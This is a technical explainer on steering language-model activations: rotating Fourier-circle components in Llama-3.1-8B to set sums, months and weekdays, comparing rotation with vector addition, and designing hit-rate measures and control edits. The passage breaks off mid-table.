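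Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, compares the circles to a residue number system in its post about the study, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. A residue number system represents a number by its remainders after division by several other numbers. Engineers usually choose divisors with no common factors, so that every divisor adds information. The divisors 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 together distinguish 30,030 numbers. Llama's six periods distinguish only 100, and some are redundant. For example, the remainder after division by 10 follows from the remainders for 2 and 5. This overlap is inefficient, but it means the answer can still be right when one circle is noisy.

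If a researcher edits only the short periods, the longer circles keep the phase of the old sum, which may or may not help. When the sum is 7 and the researcher writes 6, the rival value is 16. The untouched circle of period 20 stays at 126°, which is 18° from 6 and 162° from 16, so it favors June. When the researcher writes 12, the rival value is 2, and 7 is halfway between them, so the long circles don't favor December over February.

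This matters most for the weekday questions, where Feucht and colleagues edited only periods 2, 5 and 10. They also had to decide which number stands for which day, and their experiments seemed to support different numberings. When they patched sums between addition and weekday prompts, the results fitted a numbering in which Monday is 5. When they steered with the probes, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They say they don't have a good explanation for the difference.

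The shared phases may explain the steering result. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and Sunday is 11, and the count continues with the next Monday at 12 and Friday at 16. On the three edited circles, writing 0 through 6 is the same as writing 10 through 16, which are Saturday through Friday, as in the steering experiment. Reading the values as 10 through 16 is also more natural for the model, because with Monday as 5, sums in the weekday questions run from 6 to 25 and the values 0 to 5 never occur.

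Numbers that differ by 100 are similarly ambiguous. Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from "six months after August", which is 14, into ordinary addition prompts. The model became more likely to answer 14, but also more likely to answer 114. They suggest that the model never has to represent the hundreds when it works with months. The two numbers also have the same phase on all six circles, including the largest, which has period 100, so the phases cannot distinguish them.

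### When the edit is an exact rotation

The edit is an exact rotation of the activation if the two weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and α = 1. The rotation is centered on the point in the plane where both probes output zero. This point is the plane's origin only if the constants b_sin and b_cos are zero.

To find out what happens when the weights are longer or shorter than 1, apply the sine probe to the edited activation. If the weight vectors are at right angles, the new reading is

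ŝ + ‖w_sin‖ (αr sin θ − ŝ)

This equals the intended αr sin θ only if ‖w_sin‖ = 1. If both weight vectors instead have length 0.1, moving the activation by 0.363 along the unit vector ŵ_sin raises the reading by only 0.0363. Increasing α does not fully fix this. With α = 10, the new reading is 0.9ŝ + r sin θ, which adds the full component for 6 to nine-tenths of the old component for 7. On the circle of period 10, the resulting phase is 233°, about halfway between the angles for 6 and 7.

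The correct step follows from writing down what the edit should do to both readings. Stack the weight vectors as the two rows of a matrix W, and let δ hold the two changes that the readings need, (αr sin θ − ŝ) and (αr cos θ − ĉ). The change to the activation, Δh, has to satisfy

W Δh = δ

Many changes do, because adding anything perpendicular to both weight vectors leaves the readings alone. The smallest one has no such extra part, so it is a combination of the two weight vectors, Δh = Wᵀa for some pair of numbers a. Substituting gives WWᵀa = δ, which solves to a = (WWᵀ)⁻¹δ, and therefore

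Δh = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹δ

The matrix Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹ is the *pseudoinverse* of W. WWᵀ contains the squared lengths of the two weight vectors and their dot product, so inverting it corrects for their lengths and the angle between them. A researcher can edit several periods together by stacking their probes in W. Engels and colleagues used a pseudoinverse to write weekdays and months into activations, and Emneby and colleagues used one to steer their hidden Markov model.

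If the weight vectors are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the formula simplifies to

Δh = δ_sin w_sin/‖w_sin‖² + δ_cos w_cos/‖w_cos‖²

where δ_sin and δ_cos are the two entries of δ. With α = 1, this always rotates the readings exactly. It rotates the activation exactly only if the two weight vectors also have the same length. Otherwise, a circle in the readings corresponds to an ellipse in the activations, and the component's length changes a little as it turns.

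The appendix of Feucht and colleagues' paper describes the procedure in more detail than the main text, and the two formulas differ. The appendix divides by the squared length of the weight vector, as in the simplified formula above, whereas the main text uses the scaled vectors without this correction. The formulas agree only if the weights have length 1. Otherwise the same α can produce quite different edits, so the appendix is the better version to follow when repeating the experiment.

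The appendix's procedure also corrects the sine first, then rereads the cosine and corrects it. This works perfectly when the two probes are at right angles, because correcting the cosine then doesn't change the sine. At layer 18, almost all the probes are at right angles to one another, including probes for different periods, so editing one circle barely changes the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark similarly found that the directions for different periods in GPT-J are mostly perpendicular.

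The exception is the pair for period 20, whose weight vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.21, where 0 would mean a right angle. Suppose that these two vectors are equally long, that the radius is 1, that α = 10, and that we replace 7 with 10. The sine should become 0 and the cosine −10. The cosine reaches −10, but correcting it pushes the sine up to about 2.0. The phase is then 169° instead of 180°, which corresponds to 9.4 instead of 10. The phases on the circles with shorter periods still match 10 exactly, so the error probably matters little here. If the probes overlapped more, it could move the phase to a neighboring number. Using the pseudoinverse avoids the error with almost no extra computation.

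### The scaling factor

Feucht and colleagues used α = 10 in all their steering experiments. The edit rotates the component on each circle to the angle of the chosen value, but it also makes the component ten times as long as the one the model produced. When the model computes a 6, the sine and cosine readings stay roughly between −1 and 1, but after the edit they can reach 10. The edited activation is therefore off-distribution.

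A longer component probably has more effect because it outweighs whatever else in the model still supports the old sum. The edit doesn't change the activation's position along the straight line on which numbers also vary, and it leaves "four" and "March" in place at their own tokens, where later layers can still attend to them. Feucht and colleagues conclude from the high α that these circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Goodfire likewise concedes in a footnote to its post that enlarging the circles to many times their natural size leaves the account "compelling, but incomplete".

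Engels and colleagues dealt with competing information differently. After writing in the new weekday, they replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average over all the prompts. This removes any other trace of the old day from the token, so it can't compete with the new one. But the edit is drastic, because it also removes everything else that distinguishes the prompt at that token.

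If the model uses only the angle, a longer component should represent the same number, only more strongly. Engels and colleagues tested this on a small scale in Mistral 7B. They placed the weekday at many points inside and outside the circle, with radii from 0 to 2, and recorded which day the model then favored. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which is encouraging. But they tested a different model, at an earlier layer, and stopped at twice the usual radius, so we can infer little from this about a component ten times the usual length.

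Stretching is also likely to have side effects outside the plane. Before each attention and MLP block, Llama uses RMSNorm to rescale the activation to a standard size. An exact rotation keeps the activation's length if the circle is centered on the origin, so RMSNorm scales the edited activation by the same factor as the original. Stretching makes the activation longer, so RMSNorm scales everything outside the plane down further. For example, if an activation has length 1 and each of the five circles used for months accounts for a component of length 0.1, setting α = 10 stretches each component to length 1 and the whole activation to length 2.4. After rescaling, everything outside the five planes reaches the next block at 41 percent of its former strength. This includes any information there about the question, such as that the answer should be a month.

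Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, repeated the steering experiment independently and varied α. He found that 5 worked better than 10:

| Task | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 65% | 45% |
| Months | 79% | 66% |

The percentages are the share of trials in which the model gave the answer implied by the written value. They fell on every task when α rose above 10, and were near chance for weekdays and months by α = 20. Yudin's figures are somewhat uncertain, since his results for weekdays at α = 10 range from 44 to 55 percent across experiments. The best α for his probes also may not be the best for others. He trained his own with ridge regression, which penalizes long weight vectors, and with shorter weights the activation has to move further to produce the same reading. But the decline at high α fits the idea that a very long component damages the rest of the computation.

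A researcher should therefore try several values of α and report the smallest one that works reliably. An effect at α = 1 would be much better evidence than one at α = 10 that the model reads its sum from these circles, because at α = 1 only the angle changes.

### Choosing where and what to edit

The edit has to come after the model computes the sum and before it converts the sum into a month. For Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues chose the output of layer 18, where their patching experiments had located the sum. Without such experiments, a researcher can choose the layer by trial. For the birth-year task, Emneby and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer, tested edits with each probe on 200 pairs of prompts, and chose layer 8, where the edits had the most effect. A researcher who selects a layer this way should measure the final result on other prompts, because the prompts used to pick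 the best of 32 layers will slightly overstate that layer's effect.

Editing several layers was necessary in Othello-GPT, but it made results worse in Llama. Yudin found counting information in layers 18 through 22 and applied the edit to all five, each with α = 10. The success rate fell from 44 percent to 6 on weekdays and from 60 percent to 0 on months, as the model stopped answering with days or months at all. Results on addition were only mildly worse.

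Yudin blames the size of the combined edit. That cannot be the whole explanation, because he also divided a total α of 10 among the layers, which improved addition but still made weekdays and months worse. Perhaps the later layers are already converting the sum into a day or month, and rewriting the sum there interferes. Feucht and colleagues take the radius r from the original, unedited run. Measuring it again at each layer after editing the one before could make the component grow tenfold every time.

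The token position determines which variable the edit changes. An edit at the last token can overwrite the sum. An edit at the token "March" changes the starting month, but it has to be made in an early enough layer. When Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month at its own token, the effect faded around layers 15 to 17, once the model had copied that information to the final token.

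Each added period helps to specify the number, but a circle that the model doesn't use for the task only adds noise and length. To choose the periods, the researcher can measure the overlap with the DAS subspaces, and can also list every sum that can occur in the task and check whether any two share a phase on every edited circle. Periods 2, 5 and 10 fail this test for weekdays, whose sums span 20 values, so using them relies on the model to resolve the ambiguity.

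The researcher should then apply the probes to the edited activation and convert each pair of readings back into a phase. For a 7 changed to a 6, the phases should be 0°, 72°, 216°, 108° and 43.2°, and each radius should be α times the old one. This check catches mistakes such as swapping the sine and cosine or forgetting to correct for the length of the weights. It cannot show that the edit changed anything the model uses, since Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probe for the hidden Markov model would also have passed.

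Writing the original value back is also a useful check. With α = 1, setting a 7 to 7 should hardly change the activation. With α = 10, it lengthens the component without changing the number, so the model should still answer July. If it doesn't, lengthening the component is enough to disrupt the answer.

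## Rotation compared with other ways of moving an activation

Researchers usually steer a model by adding a fixed vector to the activation or deleting a direction from it, rather than by rotating it. Some have begun to move the activation along a curve that they fit through the model's own activations. These edits differ in what they leave unchanged and where they put the activation, and those differences determine whether an edit can set an exact value.

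### What each edit holds fixed

In this table, d is a direction of length 1 and s(u) is the point on the fitted curve for the value u:

| Edit | New activation | What stays fixed | Where the activation lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αd | everything perpendicular to d | a set distance from where it started |
| Remove a direction | h − (d · h)d | everything perpendicular to d | where its component along d is zero |
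| Rotate to an angle in a plane | the formula given earlier | everything outside the plane, and the length | at the chosen angle, as far from the center as before |
| Move to a point on a curve | s(u) | nothing from the original activation | at the same point for every prompt |

Suppose two invented activations are (3, 4, 12) and (−3, 4, 12), both of length 13, and d is the unit vector along the first axis. Adding 5d gives (8, 4, 12) and (2, 4, 12), with lengths of 15.0 and 12.8. Adding the same vector to both activations preserves the difference between them, so it cannot give them the same value along d. Removing d turns both into (0, 4, 12), but removal can only set the value along d to zero. Rotating each activation in the plane of the first two axes until its component in that plane points along d turns both into (5, 0, 12), which still has length 13.

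When a model represents a number as a point on a circle, removing the components along both directions of the circle's plane puts the activation at the center, where it has no phase.

### The argument from normalization

The main argument for rotation is that RMSNorm removes an activation's length before each block processes it, so two activations that point the same way give the block the same input. Vu and Nguyen conclude that steering should change an activation's direction and leave its length alone.

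They also show that, once normalization has removed the length, addition and removal are themselves rotations. Let h⊥ be the part of h perpendicular to d. The angle θ between h and d satisfies

tan θ = ‖h⊥‖ / (d · h)

and adding αd changes this to

tan θ′ = ‖h⊥‖ / (d · h + α)

The activation (3, 4, 12) makes an angle of 76.7° with d. Removing its component along d makes the angle 90°, as it would for any activation. Adding 5d reduces the angle to 57.7°, a turn of 19°, but if the activation were twice as long, the same 5d would turn it by only 10°. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so a researcher who adds vectors has to retune the coefficient α for each layer, while the angle of a rotation doesn't depend on the activation's length.

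Adding d to an activation turns it within the plane that contains both. This plane is different for every activation, and it includes whatever else the activation holds. Vu and Nguyen instead use one fixed plane. To find it, they take the difference between the average activations of two classes of prompts at each normalization layer. The first axis comes from the difference most similar to the others, and the second from the direction in which the differences vary most across layers. They then rotate the output of every normalization layer. This output enters the next block without being rescaled, so preserving its length keeps the block's input at its usual size.

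To compare the two kinds of plane, they rotated activations to angles all around the circle and measured the *perplexity* of the resulting text, which is high when the unsteered model assigns the text low probability. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity was 14.9 without steering. It never rose above 15.7 in the fixed plane, but reached 62.2 in the activation's own plane. The average change in perplexity between neighboring angles was 0.8 in the fixed plane and 12.3 in the activation's own plane. In five of six models, rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on the behavior they were steering.

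These controls show that the choice of plane matters, but both sides of the perplexity comparison used rotation, so it gives little evidence on how rotation compares with addition. Vu and Nguyen compared the two directly on how often models refuse requests, and tuned addition did about as well as rotation, as expected when both turn the activation in the same plane.

Even when the plane was fixed, two models with three billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles. Vu and Nguyen largely fixed this by rotating only activations with a positive component along the first axis, which leaves the activations at many tokens unchanged.

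### Steering toward true answers

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, make a stronger claim for rotation, using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Their direction μ is the difference between the average activations of right and wrong answers, scaled to length 1. If ĥ is the activation scaled to length 1 and θ is its angle to μ, the new direction is

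ĥ′ = [sin((1 − t)θ) ĥ + sin(tθ) μ] / sin θ

and multiplying by the old length gives the new activation. With t = 0 nothing changes, and with t = 1 the activation points exactly along μ. For the activation (3, 4, 12), with μ along the first axis, t = 0.25 gives a turn of 19°, the same as adding 5d. A gate sets t for each token, so that tokens already pointing toward μ turn little or not at all.

Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 34 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Adding a vector built from the same kind of averages raised this to 36 percent, and rotation raised it to 50 percent. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct went from 36 percent to 40 percent with addition and 49 percent with rotation. You et al. tuned each method separately, so the gap is unlikely to come from a badly chosen α.

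The results for free-form answers are weaker. With rotation, the share of Llama's answers that a judge model rated true stayed at 82 percent, while the share that were informative rose from 59 to 67 percent.

Strong rotation can also ruin free-form answers while multiple-choice scores keep rising. You and colleagues varied the strength on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Strength | Multiple choice correct | Free answers true | Free answers informative |
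|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 38% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 59% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 86% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 46% | 97% | 12% |

At full strength, the model's answers were almost always true but rarely of any use. This is probably because setting t = 1 in the formula turns every activation of a given length into the same vector, which erases everything else the activation held. Preserving the length does not prevent this loss. Rotation in a fixed plane is safer in this respect because it leaves the component outside the plane unchanged.

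You et al. attribute their method's advantage to preserving each activation's length. They found that the average lengths of activations for true and false answers differ by less than 1 percent at every layer, so length doesn't distinguish the two. But this doesn't show that changing the length does harm. Their rotation also turns each activation by a different angle than addition does, so comparing the two methods doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of direction.

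### What length contributes

Isolating the effect of length requires comparing edits that produce activations with the same direction but different lengths. These comparisons give more mixed results. Concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment seem to be encoded almost entirely in an activation's direction. Linear classifiers detect them just as well when activations are rescaled to length 1, and do little better than chance when given only the length. For small rotations, steering also works slightly better when the length is kept fixed.

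But for large rotations, the model's text stays more fluent if the activation also gets longer. When the edited activation has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the concept's direction, making it 20 percent longer than the original gives lower perplexity than keeping the original length. Activation lengths also typically vary by 10 to 15 percent in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen models, so there is no single natural length to preserve.

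One reason may be that RMSNorm rescales only the copy of the activation that enters a block. The residual stream keeps its length, so later blocks turn a longer activation less. A large turn at constant length also shrinks the rest of the activation. An activation that starts perpendicular to the concept and turns to a cosine of 0.7 keeps 71 percent of its original content. If it also grows by 20 percent, it keeps 86 percent.

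This gives some support to the stretching in Feucht and colleagues' edit, but setting α = 10 can lengthen the whole activation by far more than 20 percent.

Rotation can also be too weak, because it changes the direction of the activation's component in the plane but not its length. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *ORBIT* when they steered several traits at once, such as conciseness and empathy. Adding one vector per trait also works badly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the longest trait vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest and could mask its effect. Some vectors partly cancel each other, such as those for "concise" and "expert", which have a cosine similarity of −0.45.

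Ghasemi and colleagues therefore combine the planes for all the traits into one subspace. At each token they find the traits that the activation points away from and add up those traits' directions, weighting each by how far the activation points the wrong way. They then rotate the activation's component in the subspace to point along this sum. Rotating a short component changes the activation little, so they include an optional step that adds a vector afterward. They report stronger and more balanced control than with the other training-free methods they tried.

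A single joint rotation would suit numbers less well because it preserves the total length in the subspace but can shift length from one circle to another. Rotating each circle separately preserves the length in each.

### Straight lines and curves between weekdays

In an early experiment with circles, Engels and colleagues wrote a new starting day or month into the activation. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost as much effect as patching in the whole activation from a prompt with the chosen day or month. It usually had more effect than patching the top five principal components, but that comparison was uneven because the patch left the remaining components in place, where they could still support the old day or month, while the circular edit replaced them with averages. The result shows that the circle affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses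 the circle to do the addition.

They also tried a plane for weekdays that they had found with a sparse autoencoder, without fitting it to these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, it worked slightly less well than the plane of a probe trained at that layer. But when they tried each plane at layer 6, the probe's had no effect, while the autoencoder's still worked. A probe's plane may therefore be partly specific to the layer it comes from.

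Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another in a single jump. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked at what happens on the way. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", grouped the activations at layer 28 by the correct answer, and averaged each group. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. To get from day h₀ to day h₁, they compared two paths:

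straight line: (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

along the curve: s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days on the curve and t runs from 0 to 1. At 50 points along each path, they replaced the model's activation with the point on the path and recorded the probability of each day.

Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and on some tasks unrelated words became more probable near the middle than any single answer of the correct type. This is unsurprising because on a perfect circle of seven days, the middle of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 22 percent of the radius from the center. An activation there barely favors any day, so small irregularities can determine which day is most probable.

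To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if they are identical. They added up the distance from the output to the nearest point on this second curve along each path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
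| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched backward for activations that would make the output follow the second curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match is useful evidence because the search didn't start from the activation curve, although it was confined to 32 principal components.

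The order of the days is less informative than it looks because the fitted curve goes through each day's average in calendar order. The model would output the days in that order whatever the points between them meant. The two paths also begin and end at the same activations, so they give identical edits when a researcher replaces a whole value, such as changing Monday to Thursday. The choice of path matters only if the researcher stops partway, for example by adding a steering vector at half strength.

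### Seven days or a continuous ring

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested whether the points between weekdays mean anything to a model. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and fitted a ring through the average activations for the seven days. Their edit to a prompt about day s was

h ← h + s(u) − c_s

where c_s is the average activation for that day. Unlike replacing the whole activation, this keeps whatever distinguishes the prompt from other prompts about the same day.

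When the activation at the day's token was moved around the ring in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The ring therefore behaved like seven stable regions with sharp borders.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly the activation at layer 28 responds to a tiny change at layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes. This table gives the response between days divided by the response at the days:

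| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong for movement along the ring in the first two models but slight for changes in general. It weakened but did not disappear when the researchers excluded the weekday words from the output. They interpret low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is one the model normally produces. Earlier work supports this interpretation, but they caution that the link isn't certain.

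If the arcs between days held intermediate values, the most natural one would be the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly toward Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly toward Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Tuesday", but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

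Steering gave clearer evidence. The researchers used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day halfway to its neighbor on the weekday ring. This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. An equally large edit off the ring, along a direction that separates "early" from "late", moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but not on the arcs of the weekday ring.

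The arcs don't seem to represent uncertainty between two days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", activations moved inward rather than around the ring as the two days became equally likely. For pairs two days apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle stayed close to one of the two days. For neighboring days, the groups overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

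The radius may therefore carry some information about confidence, at least at layer 28, where this was measured. If the same holds for sums, stretching a component to strengthen an edit would also make the model more certain of the value.

### What this means for writing in-between values

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, while Gupta and colleagues steered mostly at layer 2 and used different prompts. To find out which difference mattered, Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment with the other team's arithmetic questions. The change was again stepwise when they steered the day's token at layer 2, and smooth when they steered the answer position at layer 28. The type of prompt therefore cannot explain the disagreement.

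The layer can probably explain the difference between the experiments' results, although the token position changed too. The effects of layer and position are hard to separate because the answer isn't available at the final position until late in the model. Steering at the final position had no effect before layer 18, and steering the day's token stopped working by layer 22. The experiments also edited different variables, the day in the question at layer 2 and the day in the answer at layer 28.

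The amount of computation remaining plausibly explains both results. After layer 28, only a few layers are left to convert the activation into scores for the seven days, so a point between two days gives a mixture of their probabilities. After layer 2, the model still has almost all of its layers left to settle on one day. The model doesn't treat the midpoint as a real value, such as noon on Monday, in either case.

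A smooth change in the output is weak evidence that the model represents the values in between. This also applies to sums, since a researcher can rotate an activation to 234° on the circle of period 10, halfway between 6 and 7, even if the model has no concept of 6.5. Neither team tested sums at layer 18, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that a continuous variable, such as color, might behave differently. If each whole number does have its own stable region, numbers would be easier to write into an activation, because small errors in the phase would matter less.

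Another problem for rotation is that the ring's center changes with context. In Gupta and colleagues' data from ordinary web text, the text before a weekday shifts the activations for all seven days together. Within each day, activations scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and subtracting the shared shift reduced this to 0.23.

Suppose the context shifts the ring by 0.6 of its radius toward 0°, and we want to write the day at 90°. Rotating around the usual center with a radius of 1 puts the activation directly above that center. Measured from the shifted center, its angle is 121°, which is closer to the next day than to the one we wanted, because days are about 51° apart. Adding the difference between the two days' averages avoids this error because the activation keeps its context's shift. The problem is probably small for calendar questions that all follow one template, but a rotation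 that works on them may produce the wrong day in more varied text.

### Checking for off-distribution activations

A researcher can use three measures to compare an activation before and after an edit: the ratio of the lengths, the cosine similarity, and the length of the change divided by the original length. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, report all three for a network that plans a round trip through a set of points. They trained probes to read which points the network would visit a few steps later, then edited the activations to raise the probes' scores for points on an alternative route. The network's preference for its next stop shifted toward that route, while random edits of the same size had little effect.

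The table sets their figures beside the earlier invented example of stretching the five month circles, here with an edit that changes 7 to 6:

| Edit | Length ratio | Cosine similarity | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing network, strength 3 | 1.03 | 0.987 | 0.15 |
| Routing network, strength 5 | 1.06 | 0.968 | 0.25 |
| Routing network, strength 10 | 1.16 | 0.896 | 0.50 |
| Month example, α = 1 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.24 |
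| Month example, α = 5 | 1.48 | 0.710 | 1.05 |
| Month example, α = 10 | 2.44 | 0.474 | 2.15 |

The strengths in the two experiments aren't comparable, because a strength of 10 means adding 10 to a probe's score for the routing network, but stretching by a factor of 10 for the months. The measures are comparable, and they show how drastic a tenfold stretch can be. They also show why the length ratio isn't enough, since it is exactly 1 for any pure rotation around the origin, however far the activation turns.

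No fixed threshold separates a safe edit from an unsafe one. A cosine similarity of 0.97 may be ordinary in one layer and extreme in another, and Askari and colleagues don't report how much their network's activations vary naturally. For the month questions, activations from prompts whose sum really is 6 would be a good reference. If these typically have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the activations for 7, an edit that gives 0.47 has clearly gone too far.

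All three measures can miss an edit that is small overall but very large relative to the normal variation along a direction in which activations vary little. Edits through a least-squares probe can do this. A researcher can detect such an edit by dividing the change along each principal component by that component's standard deviation.

If an edit to a weekday question replaces one day with another, the total output probability of the seven days should also stay about the same. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore tracked the probability of all other words, since a rise suggests that the edit has damaged more than the day. Yudin's edits at five layers failed this check because the model stopped answering with days. An edit that passes all these checks may still work through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

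## Measuring whether the output follows: hit rates and chance

A trial is a hit if the model gives the answer that the written value implies, such as June when the written value is 6. The *hit rate* is the share of trials that are hits. It needs to be compared with a *chance level*, the hit rate expected from an edit that carries no information about the written value. The chance level varies because such an edit can leave the model's answer unchanged, make it erratic, or shift it toward an answer the model tends to give anyway.

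### Setting up the trials

The test should use questions that the model answers correctly without an edit. Llama-3.1-8B answers only 65 percent of Feucht and colleagues' 288 month questions correctly. It gets all of them right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55 percent when it has to count past December. If the model mistakenly answers June to a question whose answer is July, an edit that writes a 6 will count as a hit even if it does nothing. Questions that the model gets wrong can still be worth testing separately, because the mistake often comes after the addition. When Feucht and colleagues patched the sum from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

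The answer implied by an edit should differ from the model's original answer. Feucht and colleagues steered every question to all twelve months, so for each question one of the twelve targets implied the answer the model would have given anyway. Edits with no effect would therefore score one hit in twelve, the same as random guessing, but would score zero if those trials were excluded.

Each target should appear equally often, and the targets should lie at all distances from the original answer. Suppose an edit shifts the model's answer to a neighboring month, earlier or later at random. If every target is one month away, as in the change from 7 to 6, this edit will score 50 percent without carrying any information about the target. If the targets are spread evenly over the other eleven months, it will score only 9 percent.

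As with the layer, the researcher should choose the periods and α on separate questions from those used to measure the hit rate. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, separated the questions this way when testing steering vectors for seven behaviors, such as flattering the user, in four models. The 109 settings that Raj selected shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used to choose them and 0.124 on new ones, so the selection barely inflated the effect. The side effects were less stable. The strictest limit allowed a setting to lower the score on any of three general benchmarks by at most one percentage point. Of the 24 settings that met this limit during selection, only 9 met it again on new questions. Raj notes that the test is conservative, so some of the other 15 may have done no real damage.

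The test also needs a run without any edit, on the same software. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a run with a steering strength of zero, which reveals any differences that come from the software. The model always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling cannot change the answer. In Feucht and colleagues' rotation formula, however, setting α = 0 reduces the component on each circle to zero instead of leaving it unchanged, so the comparison run has to skip the edit.

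### The table of written values and answers

Feucht and colleagues show their results in a table with a row for each written value and a column for each answer. Each cell holds the average probability of that answer over all questions. If steering works, the high probabilities lie on the diagonal, where the answer matches the written value.

The rest of the table can show how an edit fails. If the model gives the same answer whatever the researcher writes, one column stands out. If the edit does nothing, all the rows look alike, since each averages the same original answers. A diagonal parallel to the expected one suggests that the researcher numbered the answers wrongly. Feucht and colleagues' weekday patches produced such a diagonal, four places off, because they fitted a numbering with Monday as 5. Scoring them with Monday as 1 would have given a low hit rate, even though their effect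 was precise.

Choosing the numbering that fits best slightly raises the hit rate expected by chance. There are seven ways to number the weekdays in order, and 98 questions with seven targets each make 686 trials. If the model guessed at random, the best of the seven numberings would score about 16 percent instead of 14, a difference far too small to explain a strong diagonal.

Averages can also hide large differences between questions. When Feucht and colleagues looked at individual month questions, steering mostly failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". An average probability of 0.6 could mean that steering works fairly well on every question, or that it works perfectly on 60 percent of them and not at all on the rest. An average probability also differs from a hit rate. If the target answer always has a probability of 0.4 and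 every other answer has less, the hit rate is 100 percent.

### What different kinds of failure would score

For month questions whose original answer is never the target, the chance level could be any of these:

| What the edit does | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Makes the model answer with something other than a month | 0% |
| Makes it pick any month at random | 8.3% |
| Makes it pick any month except the original at random | 9.1% |
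| Makes it always answer June, with balanced targets | 8.3% |
| Makes it always answer June, when 40% of the targets are June | 40% |

If the answers and targets are otherwise unrelated, the expected hit rate is

Σ (share of targets that are a) × (share of answers that are a)

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. With twelve balanced targets this cannot exceed 1/12, however strongly the model favors one month. A researcher can estimate it without running the model again, by shuffling the targets among the trials and scoring the same answers against them.

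These calculations don't predict what a damaged model will do. In a related experiment, Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons they had identified as adding the numbers, and listed 1/12 as the chance level for the month questions. The model still correctly answered 37 percent of the questions with offsets up to twelve. A disturbed model evidently keeps some of its knowledge, and its mistakes need not be random. The researcher therefore has to measure the effect of a disturbance of the same size that carries no information about the written value.

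### Control edits

The simplest control adds a random vector of the same length as the change the real edit makes. Rotating the activation within a random plane is a closer match for a rotation edit, but the same angle then changes the activation much less, because a random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains only about √(2/4,096), or 2 percent, of an activation's length. The researcher has to scale up the control until it changes the activation as much as the real edit does.

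Vu and Nguyen also tried planes with one real axis and one random one. These gave weaker and less smooth control over refusals in most models, but still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B. A control that contains part of the real plane may therefore keep much of that plane's effect. They also found that some apparent effects of random directions came from incoherent or irrelevant text, which a simple count of changed answers would not reveal.

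A third control repeats the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels. For the Fourier probes, this means assigning the sums to the wrong prompts, fitting new sine and cosine probes, and steering with those. The method and the activations stay the same, but the new probes can keep more of the real direction than one would expect, so this control may be less strict than it seems.

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) computed a steering vector against flattery in Qwen3-14B by averaging the differences between the activations of paired examples. They compared it with random directions, with random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most, and with averages computed after randomly swapping the order within pairs. They scaled every vector to have the same effect on unrelated text, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different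 amounts. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change.

The real vector raised the score by 4.23. The controls gave:

| Control | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls stronger than the real vector | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
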